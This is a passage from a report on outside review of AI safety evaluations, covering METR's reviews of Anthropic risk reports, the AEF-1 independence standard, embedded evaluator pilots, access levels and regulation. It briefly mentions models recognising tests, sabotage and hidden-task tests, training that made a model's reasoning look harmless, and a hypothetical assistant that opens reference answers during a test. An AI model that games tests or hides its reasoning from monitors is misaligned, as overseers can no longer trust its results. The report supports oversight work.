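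At first, though, three had called it likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR objected in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk could push the results in one direction. The survey's title and wording might also have encouraged low answers, and the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, the survey would still have shown unanimous agreement that it was unlikely.

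Anthropic revealed in its correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer. METR (2026) rated this miscount a significant issue. METR had missed the error two months earlier, when it reviewed the sabotage report and accepted that all five had changed their answers.

METR considered the evidence in this report inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) had similarly said of the sabotage report that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use. Such reports are supposed to inform the decision to release a model, but a reviewer working before release would not have had the evidence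 from public use.

METR could not check everything. In the 2025 review, it received Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing behind its models had grown but could not verify them directly. It wanted to interview employees to see whether their accounts matched the company's written answers, but had completed only one interview when it published. For the 2026 survey, it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and call their review relatively lightweight.

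In November 2026, the disagreement extended to whether a threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen far more internal data than before. But the review's published companion, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors. Readers can therefore check much less of the reasoning than METR could.

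### Does review improve results?

The best evidence for outside review is the specific errors it has uncovered. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained Opus 4. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The miscounted survey answer also came to light through a follow-up question, and Anthropic's own checks had missed both problems.

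Reviews can also make reviewers less confident in results they haven't checked. Anthropic told METR privately that its own tests of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less concerned about hidden tasks, but slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught.

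The number of issues resolved is weaker evidence. An early version of the 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. After Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. A developer can resolve an issue by collecting better evidence, but also by making a claim more modest or explaining it more clearly. METR removed the miscounted answer from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording, which would make the report more accurate but would not improve the survey.

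None of these cases has a comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the errors Anthropic or OpenAI would have found with another two months of internal checking. Companies that invite reviewers may already be more careful than others. Most of the accounts come from the reviewers or the developers, who both have reasons to present the work as worthwhile. METR also agreed that the risk was low in every review of Anthropic's reports for which its overall verdict is given above. This could be because the reports were right, but it could also be because reviewers were reluctant to contradict a company that had let them in.

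A better study would randomly choose which evaluations to review, then have a separate team count the remaining errors in the reviewed and unreviewed ones. It would be cheaper to plant known faults in a test and see how many the reviewers find. Or the buyer could hire two reviewers to work separately, then compare their lists. Suppose the first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists, which makes 16 different faults. The second reviewer caught half of the faults the first one found, so she may have caught about half of all the faults. That would put the total at about 20, with four still undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because some faults are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to see.

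## Judging whether a reviewer is independent and has enough access

The statistician and the hospital pharmacist who reviewed the leaflet test have never worked for the seller. But the buyer paid them, and it had already announced the assistant to its customers. The statistician also hopes to review the next test. Anyone relying on the review should know these facts and how much the reviewers saw.

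| Question | Leaflet review | How the answer could bend a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | The buyer, with a fixed fee | Reviewers may go easy on whoever pays them, especially if the fee depends on the verdict |
| Who chose the reviewers? | The buyer | A client can pick people known for mild reviews |
| Who set the scope? | The buyer and seller together | The review can be right about everything it covers and leave out the main problem |
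| Who could edit or block it? | The seller could correct facts and ask to remove trade secrets, but could not block publication | Readers may see only the favourable part |
| What did the reviewers see? | The record, questions, marks, transcripts and logs, but no training data | They cannot rule out that the seller trained on the questions |
| How long did they have? | Eight working days | Reviewers short of time check whatever is easy to check |
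| Do they have jobs or shares at stake, or did they recently? | None with the seller or its rivals in the past four years | A former employee may trust old colleagues, and a shareholder gains from a good result |
| Do they hope for future work? | The statistician does | A harsh review could cost the next contract |

The choice of reviewer can bias a review even if every candidate is honest. Suppose the buyer considers ten people. Seven would see a serious fault in the shortage of questions that combine two parts of a leaflet, and three would call it minor. A buyer who can predict this from their earlier work can hire one of the three. A buyer who wants a lower price might instead prefer one of the seven, whose review would be harsher.

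A reviewer's tie to the client doesn't show that a finding is wrong, but it matters more when the finding is hard to check, and most when the evidence is secret. Anyone with the buyer's telephone records can repeat the count of 114 combining questions out of 300, so that count requires little trust in the reviewers. Their opinion that the marking rules were clear enough is harder to check.

It is best to ask these questions before the work begins. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath learned only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for it.

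### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test or study AI systems, published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. The nonprofit lab Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

The standard is about 19 pages long. The clauses below deal with independence and have drawn the most detailed criticism, which came from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). "Provider" means the company whose system is being tested.

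| Clause | What it asks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The provider had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by one of the provider's competitors |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation | Which ties count as relevant |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator disclosed equity stakes, including any that a competitor holds in it | Whether a stake should rule the evaluator out |
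| 2.4(5) | The evaluator stated whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor | Past jobs, past consulting and job offers |

Clause 2.2 sets a condition that an evaluator can fail. The other clauses require only disclosure, so an evaluator with many ties can satisfy them by listing the ties, and the reader has to decide how much they matter. This is reasonable in a small field where nearly everyone qualified has worked with an AI company, but it works only if the questions cover the important ties.

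### Ties that the checklist can miss

Bak-Coleman's clearest example is the employment question, which covers only people who hold both jobs at once, so someone who left the provider last month can truthfully answer "no". The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks contributors about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points to a researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

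METR's recent assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was accurately "no". METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. A less candid evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks, although the general duty in clause 2.4 arguably covers them. Adding "or in the past four years, or in talks about doing so" would close most of this gap.

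Control by a competitor is a less common problem. Clause 2.2 alone would allow Anthropic to control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the stake had an effect, it would presumably make Goodfire harsher towards OpenAI, which readers worried about lenient reviews may overlook. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

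The other criticisms concern relationships that are harder to put on a form. Bak-Coleman invents an example in which the checklist's specific questions would miss every conflict of interest. A man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job, and he worries that he would lose both the job and any future invitations if his report were critical.

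An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes the same pattern across the field. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The post applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the full details. Bak-Coleman thinks they would, and asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. The post also links to a Cochrane review of medical research, which found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer reach favourable conclusions more often than other studies.

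People involved with the forum responded to the November post by pointing to AEF-1, and that response led to the December post. Bak-Coleman also expects defenders to reply that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He argues that public trust depends on the structure, whatever the individuals intend.

The criticism of donors is weaker than the one about recent employment. A donor who owns AI shares gains from reassuring reports, but many of these donors give money because they fear AI and may prefer alarming reports. The two interests could partly cancel out or affect different findings. Neither post identifies a finding that a donor changed. Still, disclosing donors' stakes would take evaluators little effort and would let readers judge for themselves.

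Dependence on future access is a more serious problem because disclosure can't remove it. Nearly every evaluator hopes the company will invite it back. An evaluator can still disagree with a company it depends on, as METR did in November when it concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. But nobody can tell how many criticisms evaluators have softened or left out.

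### Evaluators who work inside the company

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Evaluators who work inside a company this way are called "embedded".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst failures could happen while a company uses a model internally, before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it would do some of the embedded evaluation itself, but someone who sees only the released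 model cannot check the company's monitoring.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, sets out five conditions.

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
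2. **Several evaluators.** Each company takes in more than one organisation, with different expertise, and lets them say publicly where they disagree.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may remove material only for a limited time and only to protect things like security, privacy, trade secrets and public safety.
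4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies do not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues after them.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments would see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The first condition is stricter than AEF-1 because it excludes evaluators that any leading AI company owns or governs, even a competitor of the company being evaluated. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did the heads of several groups that would carry out the evaluations. The letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight and says researchers outside the companies also need more access.

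Two arrangements show how far practice is from these conditions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the staffing and payment terms for METR's work at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for the OpenAI pilot.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
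| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | About 15 interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | It can request removal of trade secrets and other non-public information |
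| Other limits on publication | Some removals were hard even to describe | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can still say | That removals happened, and whether its findings depended on them | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is sensible for people who will handle secret models, but a company could use the same power to keep out critics. Transluce could reduce that worry by reporting how many people OpenAI turned down.

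The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter more. If Transluce found deception only in an unreleased model, the public report could not include the finding. The full version would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but outsiders could not check what happened next. Transluce can also take complaints to this committee.

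METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's removals. It also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss worse because a second expert might have read it differently. Readers can still check some of the analysis. For example, Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate under different analytical choices. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

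OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that their access falls well short of the "employee level" promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transluce agrees that its access is below that level. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet the pledge.

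Apollo Research has the longest of the published periods, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the deal. Apollo soon used that right. By 4 December, it was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models would act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Without that statement, readers might have mistaken an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

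### Who should pay for reviews

METR and Transluce took no money from the companies for this work, which removes one conflict of interest. But they still need funding to pay their staff, and relying on donors raises Bak-Coleman's complaint again.

An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small. It proposes that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, initially through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, so that an evaluator would not depend for funding on the one company it was assessing.

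Suppose the statistician in the leaflet review earned $8,000 and expects a similar review each year for the next five years. If the buyer decides who gets that work, a harsh report puts $40,000 in future fees at risk. If a fund drew reviewers at random from a pool of 20, the statistician could expect only about $2,000 of that work, and the verdict wouldn't affect that amount.

A pooled fund would still depend on the industry as a whole. If the companies chose its managers, they could favour evaluators who never embarrass any of them, and the evaluators would know this. A compulsory levy paid to an outside body would be safer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes such a body, which would handle the funding and accredit evaluators. It objects that safety claims now rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies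 selected. However, evaluators would still depend on the company for access, because no fund can force a company to grant it.

### What each level of access can establish

In January 2026, researchers proposed three levels for describing an outside evaluator's access. Each level covers both access to the model and information about it. The proposal treats the time available separately. The last two columns give the main consequences for a report.

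| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box" access: the evaluator sends prompts and reads answers, with minimal information | That the model can do something, or that a safeguard fails | Little risk to the developer, but many abilities may stay hidden |
| AL2 | "Grey-box" access, for example to the model's reasoning or a version with fewer safeguards, and substantial information | Whether a low score reflects refusals or a lack of ability | Someone could misuse the less protected version or leak trade secrets |
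| AL3 | "White-box" access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and internal activity, and comprehensive information | Whether retraining brings out a hidden ability, and whether internal signals suggest that the model recognises a test | A thief who copied the weights could run the model and strip out its safeguards |

Black-box access is much better for showing that a danger exists than for showing that it doesn't. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a hundred failed attacks may mean only that the testers lacked time or were testing a version that refused. The level of access therefore matters most when a report is reassuring.

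Apollo Research argues that evaluators need white-box access to models that may recognise a test. A model's internal activity might show whether it recognised the test, but interpreting that activity is uncertain, so access to the weights doesn't guarantee an answer.

The leaflet reviewers had black-box access to the model and a good deal of information about the test, which was enough to judge the mix of questions and the marking. To find out whether the seller had trained the model on the questions, they would have needed the training data or new questions that the seller had never seen.

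If the assistant runs on the seller's computers, the seller can record all the new questions the first time the evaluator uses them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call for "mutual privacy", which protects the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's test from the developer. One solution would be to run the model and the test on a sealed computer that neither side can read and that releases only the agreed results. Until something like that is available, the buyer should assume that a secret test can't be reused once it has run on the seller's computers, unless the contract forbids the seller from keeping the questions and someone can check that it hasn't kept them.

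Deeper access also needs more security. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, describes the risks of each type of access and controls that could reduce them. It recommends that developers and evaluators agree on common names for access tiers. Readers should also know that Google supported the project. Working on-site on the company's own devices, as in the Transluce pilot, makes a model harder to copy, but it also lets the company see what the evaluators are doing.

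### From access to assurance

A second scale, also from January 2026, rates how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, an audit of limited duration, to AAL-4, continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. AAL-1 is the recommended baseline and AAL-2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, according to the security blog RockCyber. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, according to the proposal.

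Access levels describe what evaluators receive, while assurance levels describe how far others can rely on the conclusion. An evaluator could have a model's weights and still have to trust the company that customers use the same model. METR's work at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks and relied on data that Anthropic supplied, so it seems closer to the bottom of the assurance scale, even though its access was unusually broad.

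RockCyber advises ordinary buyers to ignore the labels and ask whether the assessor saw non-public information under secure conditions or only read the vendor's marketing. The leaflet review would pass that test but would not have caught a seller who edited the logs before handing them over. The reviewers should report this limitation.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that access to companies' operations produces useful results. A reviewer with access to every transcript may have time to read only a few. If the leaflet reviewers had read a random 40 of the 400 transcripts, they could still have reported full access, but they would have had about a 48% chance of missing all seven cases in which the assistant opened the reference answers.

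Apollo Research proposes organising embedded evaluations around the developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. In the leaflet test, one such claim is that the assistant cannot see the reference answers. The reviewers could have tested it in minutes by searching every transcript for the folder's name. The report can then list each claim, the evidence examined and the result, so readers can see which claims nobody checked. Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore the findings.

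### Why developers limit access and publication

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. A stolen model can do irreversible harm, and internal data may identify customers. Anthropic removed material from the METR report to keep useful information from competitors. This may also serve the public if faster competition is dangerous, as many safety researchers believe.

Frontier Model Forum (2025) calls for secure, fit-for-purpose outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when it is appropriate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication delays, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which AEF-1's question about simultaneous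 employment does not cover.

Delaying publication makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, because publishing it early puts users at risk. A delay makes much less sense for a wrong score or an unsupported claim, since buyers may be relying on it. If the leaflet reviewers found a way to make the assistant reveal customers' questions, they should give the seller a few weeks to fix it, but they should publish the low score on combining questions straight away.

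Secrecy is harder to accept when the company alone decides what is secret, as OpenAI did with its draft paper in the gpt-oss review. An evaluator can reduce this problem by getting three rights in writing before starting work: to say that the company removed something, to say whether the conclusion depends on it, and to show the full version to someone the company's managers don't control. METR had the first two rights at Anthropic. Transluce has all three to some extent, if the Safety and Security Committee is as independent as the pilot's terms describe.

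### What the law requires

As of December 2026, European Union and California laws specify what developers must evaluate and disclose in more detail than who must check their work.

| Rule | Binding? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties of developers | Yes, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing |
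| EU AI Act, powers of the Commission | Yes | The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can fine a developer that refuses access |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Signatories use it to show that they meet the Act's duties. It includes outside evaluation |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers of the most advanced models | They must publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved |
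| AEF-1, the embedded-evaluator letter and companies' own pledges | No | They set expectations that evaluators and companies can adopt |

Under the Code of Practice, signatories commit to evaluations that are internally valid (free of methodological faults), externally valid (evidence of how the model behaves outside the test) and reproducible (others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions). They also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. The two main exceptions are for models at least as safe as one already assessed, and for developers that searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. A developer that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's duties, but it can show compliance in another way.

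The Code calls for appropriate access but doesn't define it exactly. The three access levels are meant to fill that gap. The European Commission has also published a workshop report on evaluators' qualifications and independence, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and has asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. The Act lets it request access through APIs and other technical means, including source code. A draft implementing act would define this access in more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that welcomed the draft in April, it covers model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's employees have. This would give the Commission's evaluators roughly the access that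 the September letter asks companies to grant voluntarily, and they would not need an invitation to return.

SB 53 does not require a developer to hire an outside evaluator, and a company that used none can comply by saying so. The law also doesn't spell out the terms a reader would want to know, such as who paid and what the company removed. Meeting the legal requirements is therefore weak evidence of safety. METR (2025) similarly does not believe that its template for a company safety framework, which draws on the Code and SB 53, reduces risks to acceptable levels.

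California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), so stronger rules may follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. A mandatory audit would do this if the company picked the reviewer, set the scope and edited the report, because the company could point to a legal certificate when something went wrong.

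None of these rules on outside evaluators would help the leaflet buyer, because its seller builds a product on a model and is not a leading AI developer. The buyer has to write its reviewers' rights into the contract: access to the logs at their source, a ban on keeping the test questions, ten days for the seller to correct facts, and no veto over publication.
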